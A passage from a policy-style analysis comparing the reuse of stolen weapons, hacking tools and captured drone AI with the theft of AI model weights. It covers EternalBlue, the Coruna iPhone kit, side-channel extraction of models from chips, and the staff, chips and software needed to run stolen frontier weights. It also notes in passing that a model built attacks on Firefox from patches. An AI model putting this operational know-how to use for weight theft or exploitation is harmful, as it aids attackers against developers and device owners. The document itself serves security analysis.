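| Tu-4 (B-29) | July 1944 | May 1947, 34 months | By 1949, about 5 years | Sheet metal, new materials, gun controls | About 5 years behind; jets began replacing it in 1954 |
| K-13 (Sidewinder) | September 1958 | October 1959, 13 months | 1962, about 3½ years | Propellant and seeker | Original still in production |
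| Iranian flying wings (RQ-170) | December 2011 | November 2014 by Iran's account, 3 years | No public evidence | Stealth and sensors | Shape similar, performance unproven |
| WS-10 (class of the AL-31F) | Bought from 1992 | In service around 2010, about 18 years | During the 2010s | Single-crystal turbine blades | Decades behind |
| LUCAS (Shahed-136) | Early 2024 | Shown July 2025, about 18 months; combat February 2026 | Not by March 2026 | Little, apart from the original's payload | Russia was moving to jet-powered models |

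## How quickly stolen software tools were reused

A thief needs no factory to copy a hacking tool, so stolen tools are a closer comparison for model weights than bombers or missiles.

However, a hacking tool needs suitable targets. It uses code called an exploit to take advantage of a vulnerability, which is a mistake in someone else's software. When the software's maker learns of the mistake, it can publish a correction, or patch. The exploit then fails on machines with the patch installed but still works on the others. The most prized exploits are zero-days, which use a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

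A stolen exploit can therefore be ready to use on the first day and nearly useless a year later. The harm it does depends on how fast the thief acts, when the software's maker learns of the flaw, and how many people install the fix.

### EternalBlue

The best-dated case is that of EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, developed it. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools from the "Equation Group", the name security companies use for a team they believe belongs to the NSA. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, dates the first clear sign that the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue to 8 January 2017, when they posted a list of their files.

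The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Microsoft published the patch on 14 March, nine weeks after the list appeared. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers put the exploit itself online for anyone to download.

Attackers were using the stolen exploit within ten days. AskWoody's *If you didn't get MS17-010 installed six weeks ago*, a post on a site that advises Windows users, dates the first clear evidence of infections to 24 April. Criminals also used the exploit that month to make hijacked computers mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. The security company Proofpoint thought this operation might have been larger than the WannaCry attack that followed. Mining leaves a computer usable, so many victims may never have noticed.

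The best-known attack, WannaCry, began on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It was ransomware, which locks people's files and demands payment to unlock them. It hit more than 150 countries, affecting hospital computers in Britain, railways in Germany and Russia, and cash machines in China. Microsoft described it as ordinary ransomware that could spread by itself because it used publicly available exploit code. The leak had supplied the exploit, which was probably the hardest part to make.

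NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars, but Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's in the hundreds of millions, so the totals are rough. Western governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. If they were right, two states had used an American tool in their own attacks within eleven weeks of the leak.

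### Why the damage came after the patch

Microsoft had published its patch 59 days before WannaCry, but many victims who could have installed it had not. Large organisations often test updates before installing them, and a hospital cannot easily switch off machines that staff are using. Microsoft also didn't explain where the flaw had come from, so the patch was easy to mistake for routine maintenance. After 14 April anyone who followed security news could see that it was urgent, but that left only four weeks to install it before the attack.

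Other owners had no patch to install. The March patch did not cover Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 or Windows 8, which Microsoft no longer supported. Microsoft released emergency patches for these systems only on the evening of 12 May, during the attack. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) points out that Microsoft had built the XP patch in February. The security company Rapid7 (2017) noted that many "aftermarket" copies of Windows were also in use and could not be patched at all.

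WannaCry's design limited the damage. The program checked a web address that nobody had registered, and it stopped running once researchers took control of that address. New infections then tapered off. This was lucky, since attackers don't have to include a way for outsiders to stop their software.

When NotPetya struck, patches had been available for every affected version for more than six weeks, and WannaCry had made the need for them widely known. But NotPetya is weaker evidence about patching, because it could also spread between computers without the NSA's exploits.

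### Chinese groups that had the tools first

In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group, which it calls Buckeye, had been using some of these tools a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Symantec's *Buckeye* dates the first known attack to 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared in public. The group attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. In both attacks it installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA-linked program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer.

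Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the one that later leaked, and it supported newer editions of Windows. The group also never used the NSA's program for managing its tools, which suggests it had only a few of those tools. Symantec's best-supported explanation is that Buckeye recorded network traffic during an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from that recording. Symantec considers a badly protected NSA server or a disloyal insider less likely. The EU's cybersecurity team, CERT-EU, says it is unknown how Buckeye got the tools.

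If Symantec's explanation is right, the NSA exposed the exploit by using it, without anyone breaking into the agency, much as Taiwan exposed the Sidewinder missile that hit a Chinese jet without exploding. Rebuilding the exploit still took skill. One step of the attack needed information about the target computer's memory, which Buckeye obtained through a different zero-day that it had found or acquired. By September 2016 it had an improved version of the attack that worked on more computers. Few captors would have been better prepared, because Buckeye had been breaking into foreign organisations since at least 2009.

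Buckeye's exploit stayed in use after Microsoft released a patch and after the group had apparently disbanded. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed one of the two vulnerabilities the exploit needed. Buckeye seemed to stop work that summer, and in November the United States indicted three alleged members. Yet somebody was still using the exploit in September 2018, presumably against computers that lacked the patch. Somebody also produced a new version on 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft fixed the second vulnerability.

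In 2021 Itkin and Cohen showed an earlier case, in which APT31, another Chinese group, copied an exploit from the NSA's team. The exploit let an intruder who was already inside a Windows computer take full control of it. The NSA team's original dates from 2013 or earlier. Microsoft patched the vulnerability in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31, whose copy Itkin and Cohen call Jian.

Jian and the original share arbitrary values that don't affect how the exploit works. One is a pair of characters that mean nothing together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, according to speakers of those languages. Jian also contains details from two versions of the original, one for older 32-bit computers and one for 64-bit computers. Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual files. Recordings of network traffic alone would probably not have supplied them so completely.

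APT31's programmers do not seem to have fully understood the exploit. They kept code for Windows 2000, which never had the vulnerability, and left in a message describing the wrong kind of mistake. They also changed one numbering scheme only halfway, perhaps for fear of breaking something. They were still able to use the exploit. The defence company Lockheed Martin caught it and reported it to Microsoft, which suggests that APT31 had used it against an American target.

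Itkin and Cohen suggest three ways APT31 could have obtained the files. It may have captured them during an NSA attack on a Chinese network, captured them during an NSA attack on someone else's network that APT31 was also watching, or broken into the NSA's own equipment. In the first two cases, the NSA would have exposed the exploit by using it, as with Buckeye. Only the third would be the kind of theft that AI developers try to prevent.

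The dates stored in Jian's files suggest that APT31 took about six months to turn a copied exploit into a finished tool, which it then had for almost two years before the patch. The copied exploit dates from 27 October 2014, and the finished tool around it from 6 May 2015. Programmers can falsify such dates, but these agree with other traces in the files. Nobody outside the group knows how long it had held the exploit before October 2014.

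### Exploits for sale

An insider can save a buyer all of this work. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris that builds hacking tools for the US government and its allies. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia reports in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that Williams stole at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million. He kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had asked about the thefts.

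The US Department of Justice, in a release with the same title, adds that the thefts cost the employer $35 million. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned the broker Operation Zero over eight stolen tools. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that, according to the Treasury, the broker had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

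The contracts also included regular payments for follow-on support, which shows that the broker expected to need tacit knowledge as well as the code. Phone and computer makers change their software constantly, so someone who knows an exploit well has to keep adjusting it.

These statements contain no information about when anyone first used the stolen components, or against whom. The US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, said the components would have given Russia access to millions of devices. She was describing what the tools could do, and prosecutors have an interest in making a crime sound serious.

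Google has documented a sale or leak by tracking the attacks that followed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone-hacking kit of the same name, whose 23 exploits could together break into phones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google first saw parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same exploits against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on many fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency.

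The first users chose their targets carefully, while the last group, who were criminals, attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited their websites. The criminals had added their own program for stealing money, with notes in Chinese, to a kit whose original notes were in fluent English. They did not need the skill to write such exploits themselves. A security specialist quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) thought the kit, Coruna, had cost millions of dollars to develop.

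Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that nobody has established how the kit got out, so any link to Williams is unproven. Google also calls the route unclear and suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) found that Coruna was an updated version of tools from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had targeted Kaspersky employees' iPhones in 2023. The original developers had kept adding support for new Apple processors, so whoever obtained Coruna benefited from years of maintenance.

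Apple had patched all of Coruna's vulnerabilities before Google saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). A fix for one of the main vulnerabilities had been available since January 2024, so the criminals were attacking phones that had not been updated for almost two years. They evidently found enough of these phones to make the effort worthwhile.

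A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, spread in a similar way and then became public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes several groups using it from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One group's copy did not account for a version of Apple's software that was already two months old, which suggests that someone else had written it some time earlier. The Russian group that had used Coruna was using DarkSword by December.

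iClarified's *Hackers Leak 'DarkSword' iPhone Exploit Used in Real Attacks* (2026) reported on 23 March 2026 that someone had posted DarkSword on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 26 March Proofpoint saw a different Russian group send emails that led to DarkSword. The posted copy came from the first Russian group's attack sites, and the second group was using the same version (The Hacker News, 2026). Proofpoint blocked the messages to its customers, but nobody knows whether any of the messages sent to other people succeeded.

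Apple had already fixed these vulnerabilities too, but the phone-security company iVerify estimated that about 270 million devices were still vulnerable, according to Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk*. Apple took the unusual step of putting a warning on the lock screens of phones with older software.

### Claude Code

The leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is different because Claude Code is not an attack tool. People who wanted to use it did not have to find vulnerable targets or act before those targets were patched.

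Anthropic itself caused the leak, days after it had accidentally revealed an unreleased model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). According to *Inside Claude Code*, an update published on 30 March 2026 included a file that let anyone recover about 1,900 files of readable code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, noticed and posted the code online. Anthropic quickly withdrew the update, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

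Anthropic could send takedown notices to people who posted its code, so some programmers rewrote the code instead of copying it. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used an AI tool to convert it into another programming language, Python. International Business Times UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* reports that tens of thousands of people had bookmarked Jin's version within hours. Bookmarks show interest, but they are weak evidence that the new version worked as well as Anthropic's.

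Even so, in this case one person with an AI assistant produced a new version of a large program almost immediately, whereas the Soviet copy of the B-29 first flew almost two years after Stalin ordered it. As AI gets better at programming, people who steal source code will probably need less time to understand and adapt it.

### Public leaks and quiet thefts

| Tool | When outsiders got it | First known reuse | When the public learned of the reuse |
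|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code source | 30 March 2026, public | Within a day or so | At once |
| DarkSword | By 23 March 2026, public | 26 March 2026 | Within days |
| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017, public | By 24 April 2017 | Within weeks |
| Coruna | Unknown | Summer 2025, by a second group | March 2026 |
| Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar | Unknown, by March 2016 | 31 March 2016 | May 2019 |
| Jian | Unknown, by October 2014 | 2015 or earlier | February 2021 |
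| Trenchant components | From April 2022 | No public date | Resale announced February 2026 |

Once a tool was public, outsiders began using it within hours to about ten days, and the largest attacks came within weeks. This fits what happened when model weights leaked. Attackers had a reason to hurry because more people install a patch every day, which leaves fewer targets.

The delay may well be longer after a quiet theft. APT31 apparently spent about six months on Jian, and Buckeye had to find a substitute for part of its exploit. But nobody outside the group knows both the day of capture and the day of first use in any of these cases. The reuse in Jian stayed hidden for about six years, even though the NSA's original was on the public internet for almost four of them.

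Secrecy also kept the tools useful. APT31 could use Jian against fully updated computers until March 2017 because Microsoft did not know about the flaw. By contrast, Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the exploit became public. Publishing a stolen exploit gives it to everyone, but also prompts its potential victims to protect themselves.

Patching reduced that value only gradually. The Buckeye exploit was still in use 18 months after Microsoft's first fix, and criminals were still profiting from Coruna nearly two years after one of Apple's fixes. A patch can also help attackers at first by revealing where the flaw was, as happened when GLM-5.3 used patches to produce its attacks on Firefox.

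### Where the comparison with weights fails

When the NSA learned that it had lost EternalBlue, it could warn Microsoft, and Microsoft could fix the flaw with a patch that blocked the exploit on every machine that received it. No one can disable a stolen AI model this way, because the thief runs the weights on machines that the developer cannot reach, and an update changes only the developer's own copies.

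A stolen model keeps its abilities, though it loses its advantage over time as rivals publish equally good models. Coruna cannot break into an up-to-date iPhone, whereas a model that can write programs or plan a hacking campaign today will still be able to do so in five years. If a thief uses the model to look for vulnerabilities, software makers can patch the ones it finds, and the thief can use it to look for more. It may find fewer as defenders search the same software with better models, but that decline is much slower than the one a single patch can cause.

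Weights also keep producing the same output without maintenance, as long as the thief stores the software that runs them. A stolen exploit needs someone like Williams to adjust it when a change by Apple or Microsoft breaks it.

A stolen zero-day loses most of its value if the theft becomes known, so the thief has a reason to keep quiet. A thief exposed for stealing model weights would still risk sanctions or prosecution, but would keep a working model, and so may be more willing to sell copies. The Coruna kit went from a surveillance company's customer to ordinary criminals in about ten months, and each seller could keep a copy. A model could spread from a state to criminals in the same way, although few criminals have the chips to run a large one.

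Weights are easier to protect than exploits in one respect, because a developer can keep them on its own servers and send out only the model's answers. Rivals can learn from those answers through distillation, but they cannot recover the weights from them. An exploit has to reach its target to work, and Buckeye and perhaps APT31 got theirs because the NSA had sent them across networks that other people were watching. Weights lose this protection when the model has to be stored on the device that uses it, as in some drones.

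## What was learned from captured devices that carry AI

A drone that has to find its target while the enemy jams its radio must carry a model on board. Anyone who captures the drone has a computer that contains the model's weights. How useful that is depends on how much of the system's capability is in the drone rather than with the people who build and operate it.

Most of the examples come from the war in Ukraine, and the evidence for them is weak. Nearly all of it is press reports based on statements by soldiers, manufacturers, intelligence agencies and state media, who all have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

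### Bumblebee

Bumblebee is a small four-rotor attack drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. A pilot flies it towards a target, locks on and flips a switch. Software on the drone then steers it by camera for the rest of the attack, so jamming the pilot's signal no longer helps the defender. C. J. Chivers (2025) followed its use in Ukraine for The New York Times, from the first combat trials in December 2024. In April 2025 two Bumblebees attacked a Russian armoured vehicle that had a jammer and was covered in anti-drone protection, and the second immobilised it.

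Two days later the Center for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone maker near Moscow, published its findings on a Bumblebee recovered near the front. It reported that the drone could fly complex routes in radio silence, without satellite navigation or a pilot. The following month a Russian ultranationalist group that trains and equips soldiers published a 49-page report by Aleksandr Lyubimov, who organises combat-drone exhibitions. Lyubimov had also found a photograph of a broken Bumblebee on Reddit. The person who posted it had got the drone in late 2024 from the rubbish at a National Guard site in Michigan.

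The two days are counted from the strike rather than the capture. The date Russia recovered the drone is unknown, and Bumblebees had already been in combat for about four months, so the analysis could have taken weeks or longer. Even so, Russian analysts understood what the drone did, and roughly how, within half a year of its first trials.

That understanding did not lead to a copy or a defence. Lyubimov listed flaws, such as poor protection against the weather, but saw no effective countermeasure and expected none soon. The only sure way to stop a Bumblebee was to shoot it down, which soldiers at the front had worked out for themselves.

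A Ukrainian captain who brings new technology into one of the brigades using Bumblebee told Chivers that the drone stood out for its firmware and flight software, not its hardware. The developers collected data from combat flights and kept sending out updates, which the drone teams downloaded. One pilot said that at first only a professional could fly a Bumblebee, but that a beginner now could. Russian engineers who took apart an early wreck would have had the early software.

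Chivers reports that early versions of Underdog, a similar Ukrainian guidance module that attaches to other makers' drones, could take control of a drone 400 metres from the target. By summer 2025, modules running the fifth version of the software could do so from 2,000 metres.

Some of the software may never cross the front line. The name of Bumblebee's flight software, BeeQGroundControl, suggests it is based on QGroundControl, a free program that runs on the operator's tablet or laptop.

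### Hornet

Hornet is a larger, fixed-wing drone from the same company, now called Perennial Autonomy. It has a 2.2-metre wingspan, weighs about 15 kilograms and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. Ukraine has used it since spring 2025, mostly against lorries far behind the Russian front. For *American Hornet*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi, Shumlianskyi (2026) relied on Russian analyses and other public reports to avoid helping Russia. The article is therefore a fair guide to what Russian groups had published by May 2026.

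By then they had collected many wrecks and identified the motor, the battery cells, the two daytime cameras and the radio frequencies. The control signal uses the same bands as many Russian handheld radios, so Russian troops who jam it may also jam their own radios. The satellite antenna has no extra shielding against jamming, so they guessed that Hornet does not depend on satellite navigation and may use the receiver mainly to detect interference. An engineer can work out all of this from a wreck without reading any code.

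The software seems to have been harder to get than the hardware. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, also from May, cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express as saying that Russia had reverse-engineered the hardware but had not obtained the software that makes it work. Neither outlet is well placed to know what a Russian laboratory has. If they are right, the software may have been encrypted, or the crash may have wrecked the computer.

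Hornet also has a programmable self-destruct mode, which Shumlianskyi reports can work differently in different configurations. It is not public whether this mode erases or destroys the computer, but it did not prevent Russia from obtaining the rest of the drone.

Ukraine kept using Hornet in large numbers. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes, cites an unnamed defence source for more than 10,000 launches against targets in Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance. So by September the captured wrecks had probably not given Russia a decisive countermeasure, although Ukraine could afford to lose many drones at perhaps $5,000 to $12,000 each.

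Russia did develop defences against Hornet. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer of the company that had analysed Bumblebee, listed several in July in Вести.ru's *Конструктор заявил о намерении России добиться паритета в "марсианских" БПЛА*: troops can hear Hornet's motor, detect it by radar or camera, and attack it with gunfire or small piloted drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia unveils two counter-drone systems to stop Ukrainian UAVs* reports that the makers of a new Russian interceptor drone name Hornet as one of its targets. None of these defences requires a captured Hornet.

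On 6 December 2026, Kuzyakin announced that the company had broken into Hornet's computer. According to *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026), he told the state news agency TASS that engineers had made the drone fly "in its sleep", finding and destroying imaginary targets, until they fully understood how it worked. He said they had also gained access to protocols and data libraries used by the Ukrainian military.

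This is technically plausible. Engineers can connect a drone's computer to a simulator that supplies artificial camera images and sensor readings. The computer responds with steering commands, and the simulator calculates the drone's next position and sends new inputs. Engineers could do this with a computer from a wreck even if they could not extract the model's weights, so the announcement does not establish that Russia has a copy of the model.

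Kuzyakin's company makes drones, and the reports include no code or recordings that outsiders could check. The announcement is compatible with the reports from May, because the engineers may have succeeded in the seven months between. How long they needed overall depends on when Russia recovered its first Hornet. The Kyiv Post reported fragments of a previously unseen drone, thought to be a Hornet, after an attack on Monday 3 March. 3 March was a Monday in 2025, so the first fragments would date from 21 months before the announcement.

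Kuzyakin had already described the drone's behaviour in some detail in October, in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Hornet flies a set distance in a set direction, turns along a road marked on its stored map, and starts looking for the types of object on its list. Kuzyakin argued that this is not "smart AI". A Russian designer has an obvious reason to belittle an American drone, but the description is plausible and could have been written without access to the code.

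Copying was still a plan in December. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) reports that Kuzyakin called the study of foreign technology an important part of work on Russia's own autonomous drones. Military commentator Yuri Knutov said engineers would be able to adapt Hornet's machine vision to Russian weapons and spacecraft, according to Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026).

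Knutov also expected the break-in to reveal Hornet's radio frequencies, although Russian groups had already described them months earlier. He linked Hornet's vision system to American exploration of Mars. This link probably goes back to the first analysis of Bumblebee, written 20 months earlier from one wreck. Its author assumed that the drone descended from NASA's Mars helicopter and nicknamed it "Martian". Janes, however, reports that Perennial Autonomy developed Hornet's guidance itself.

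Russia may not need an exact copy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) concludes that Ukraine usually innovates first, but Russia is good at copying its advances and using them at scale. Russia already had drones that could home in on a target by camera before Hornet appeared, so Hornet's software would only save it time in improving them.

### V2U and Lancet

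Ukraine has taken apart Russian AI drones too. The most advanced is probably the V2U, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and can choose its own targets. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study, reports that Ukrainian analysts examining downed drones found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. It reportedly ran a version of YOLOv5, a free network for recognising objects in images. The analysts also recovered some of the software, which suggested that Russia was working on a version of the drone to carry supplies.

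V2U drones that came down in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, so an operator could have steered them. The most informative discovery was that those from October and November had no modem or other external link. They had no way to receive commands, so they must have chosen their routes and targets themselves.

Parts that are present can be harder to interpret, because a powerful chip shows only what software a drone could run. The Lancet, an older Russian attack drone, contained an Nvidia Jetson TX2. Faragasso concluded in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* that the chip let the drone find and track objects autonomously, alone or in a group. But Ukrainian specialists who studied later footage of a Lancet hitting a naval drone told Bondar that the Lancet's path looked more like that of a drone under human control.

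Bondar learned more about Lancet's software from an interview in which a Lancet operator mentioned a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the last moments of an attack. Bondar matched the name to IRRA, apparently the same software, which Lancet's manufacturer advertises for civilian work such as inspecting energy infrastructure.

Ukraine had little reason to copy either computer, since anyone can download YOLOv5 and Nvidia sells its boards commercially. The discoveries were more useful for tracing suppliers. Bondar counts 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and similar systems. American companies made 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Faragasso reports that someone taped over the Czech maker's logo on some Lancet motors, and calls for tighter controls on sales. Controls on sales evidently had limited effect, because the V2Us of 2025 had a newer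 Nvidia computer than the Lancets examined in 2023.

Removing the modem protected the V2U from jamming, but everything the drone needed in flight then had to be on board. Samuel White points out that a captured drone may hold only a fraction of a system that relies on remote servers, though this applies much less to a drone like the V2U. Jamming therefore pushes designers to put more of the capability on the drone itself, where the enemy can capture it.

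### Phones and other consumer devices

Companies that put models in phone apps give a copy to every customer. An Android app arrives as a compressed archive that anyone can unpack, so copying an unprotected model takes minutes. Encryption gives only limited protection, because the phone has to decrypt the model before running it, and a researcher who controls the phone can then read the weights from memory. A drone that has to work without a communications link has the same weakness, since it must carry the key as well as the encrypted model.

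*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined about 46,700 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of the apps that contained machine-learning models, 41 percent did not protect them. Using fairly simple techniques, the researchers extracted models from 66 percent of the apps that had some protection. These figures are old, and some of the unprotected models may have been free ones not worth protecting. The results still show that device owners could often obtain the weights without a well-equipped laboratory.

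In 2024 researchers at North Carolina State University showed that a captor could identify every layer of an AI model without reading the device's memory. *Researchers demonstrate new technique for stealing AI models* (Shipman, 2024) describes how they placed a probe on a Google Edge TPU, a chip that runs small models on devices, to record its electromagnetic field, which changes as the chip works through each layer. They compared the signal from the first layer with 5,000 recordings from an identical chip and chose the closest match. They used that match to decide which 5,000 recordings to compare with the second layer, and repeated the process for the remaining layers.

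They reported 99.91 percent accuracy in recovering the model's design, meaning the number, type and settings of its layers. Aydin Aysu, one of the researchers, said they could then recreate the model or something very close to it. However, someone with only the design would still need data and computing power to train new weights.

The method also requires access to the device while it is running the model, and a second device of the same kind. An army that recovers a working drone computer with a commercial chip could meet both conditions.

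### How onboard models differ from frontier models

For a drone like Bumblebee or Hornet, the capability is divided roughly like this:

| Part of the system | Where it is | What someone who captures the drone gets |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe, motor, cameras and radios | On the drone | A specimen, often damaged |
| Recognition model and autopilot | On the drone | The version installed that day, if they can read it |
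| Map and list of target types | On the drone, loaded before the flight | The data for one mission |
| Operator's software | On a computer behind the front | Nothing |
| Flight recordings and retraining | With the developer | Nothing |

Weights account for much more of the value of a frontier AI system than of a drone. Frontier models are also far larger. The largest standard version of YOLOv5 has about 87 million weights, so a model with a trillion is more than 10,000 times its size. Drone designers have to keep their models small because the onboard computer has little memory and runs on a battery.

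A small model of this kind does one job with one kind of camera. If Russia has extracted Hornet's model, it has a network trained to find Russian vehicles in pictures from Hornet's cameras. To use it against Ukraine, Russian engineers would have to retrain it on Ukrainian vehicles, probably with images from their own cameras. The model might be more useful for defence, because they could show it thousands of pictures of camouflaged lorries and see which ones it missed. Aysu warns more generally that outsiders can study stolen models to find their weaknesses. A frontier model would not need this retraining, because it can write programs for a thief as well as for its owner.

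The AI models on drones also go out of date quickly, as armies change their vehicles, camouflage and tactics. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertises Mushtra-E, a system that lets military units retrain their drones' models on images from their own flights. Bondar warns that Kronshtadt often promises more than it delivers, but the product shows what customers want. Kuzyakin calls the constant updating of drone software "war by subscription" (Алешин, 2026, *Эксперт Кузякин рассказал, как обновление прошивки поменяло беспилотники*). Someone who captures a drone gets only the version on it, without later updates. Frontier models also go out of date, but not because an opponent changes its equipment or tactics.

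The time Russian engineers spent getting into Hornet's computer is a poor guide to weight theft for another reason. They had to start from wreckage and find a way to run or read what was inside. Someone who copies weights from a developer's server can skip that step, unless the developer has encrypted the file and kept the key where the thief can't get it.

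## What a weight thief would still need

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs code that matches the model's design, software to run it, chips, electricity, scaffolding and people who can make these work together. The Soviet Union had to build reactors before it could use Fuchs's plans, but a weight thief can download or rent most of what they need, largely because people who use open-weight models need the same things.

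Nobody has published an account of setting up a stolen frontier model. The times here are rough estimates for engineers who already run large open-weight models, and they assume the thief has an unencrypted file.

### Code, software and staff

A weights file contains thousands of named blocks of numbers, and the model code specifies what to do with each block and in what order. Developers of open-weight models publish this code and usually store the weights in a standard format that free tools can read. A developer of closed models may use its own format.

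The names and dimensions of the blocks reveal much of the design, including the number and width of its layers. They don't reveal some details, such as how the model keeps track of word order, but the thief can guess these, run the model on ordinary text and measure how well it predicts the next token. A wrong guess usually makes the predictions much worse, so the thief can tell when a guess is right. The thief also needs the tokenizer, a small file that converts text into the numbered tokens the model was trained on.

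The code and tokenizer are much easier to steal than the weights because they take up only a few megabytes. With the code, a capable group could probably get a first answer from the model within days. Without it, the work might take two to six weeks, or less if the design resembles a published one.

Inference software splits the model across chips and combines many users' requests to keep the chips busy. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang do this well enough for commercial services. Adding support for an unfamiliar model design might take an engineer a few days to a few weeks, but matching the developer's efficiency could take months.

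The type of chip matters too. A developer may have written its code for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says there are none of these in China. The same weights can run on other chips, but a Chinese thief would have to rewrite the code for Nvidia or Huawei chips and check that the model's answers still matched. ChinaTalk considers the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question.

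Scaffolding for a chatbot is simple. An agent that programs or hacks for hours needs more, including tools for running commands and ways to keep notes and recover from errors. Free scaffolding of this kind exists, and thousands of people have copies of Claude Code's leaked source. Developers often train a model with their own tools, so it may make more mistakes with unfamiliar ones until the thief adjusts them.

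Running a finished model takes fewer people than training one. Two or three good engineers could probably keep a single server going. But a service for millions of people needs staff to handle breakdowns, security and customers at all hours, and a thief who wants to keep the theft secret cannot recruit them openly.

| Item | Do open tools supply it? | Time a capable group would need |
|---|---|---|
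| Model code and file format | Yes, if the design is published | Days with the stolen code, 2 to 6 weeks without it |
| Inference software | Yes | Days to weeks for a working copy, months for high efficiency |
| Chips and power | No | Days to rent one server, months to obtain thousands of chips |
| Scaffolding | Mostly | Days for a basic version, weeks for a good one |
| Staff | No | None if they already run large models, otherwise months |

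A group can do most of these tasks at the same time, so the total delay is closer to the length of the longest task than to the sum of them all. The group can also do much of the work before the theft by practising on an open-weight model of similar size.

### How many chips a trillion weights need

A stolen model with a trillion weights would fill about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) at one byte per weight. If the developer stored each weight in two bytes, the thief can round it to one, usually with little loss of quality.

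The chips running a model have to hold its weights in their own fast memory. An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 GB, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. If the weights take up 1,000 GB, 128 GB is left. If the software needs 28 GB of that as working space, 100 GB remains for users' text.

That is less than it sounds. For every token in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results to avoid recalculating them. The amount varies several-fold between designs, but 100 kilobytes per token is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, an agent working with 100,000 tokens of code and notes uses 10 GB, and ten such agents fill the server.

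One user therefore needs the same eight chips as ten users. The chips would also be fast enough. To produce a token, they must read the weights that token uses from memory, and eight H200s can read about 38,000 GB a second. If every token used the whole model, the limit would be 38 tokens a second. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the network. If that part has 40 billion weights, the limit rises to about 960 tokens a second. Real speeds are far lower because the chips also have to exchange results, but they are still comfortable for one person.

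The number of chips a thief would need to run a thousand agents depends on the thief's skill. The simple way takes 800 chips in 100 separate servers, each holding a full copy of the weights and running ten agents. A better engineer would spread one copy across ten servers, using 80 chips. Together, those ten servers have 11,280 GB of memory, enough for the weights (1,000 GB), working space (280 GB) and all thousand agents (10,000 GB).

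The 80 chips would also be fast enough if each agent averaged 10 tokens a second, including time spent waiting for programs to run. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, good engineering cuts the monthly bill from about $1.7 million to about $170,000. Tacit knowledge still helps the owner here, because the software is free but getting the most out of it takes experience.

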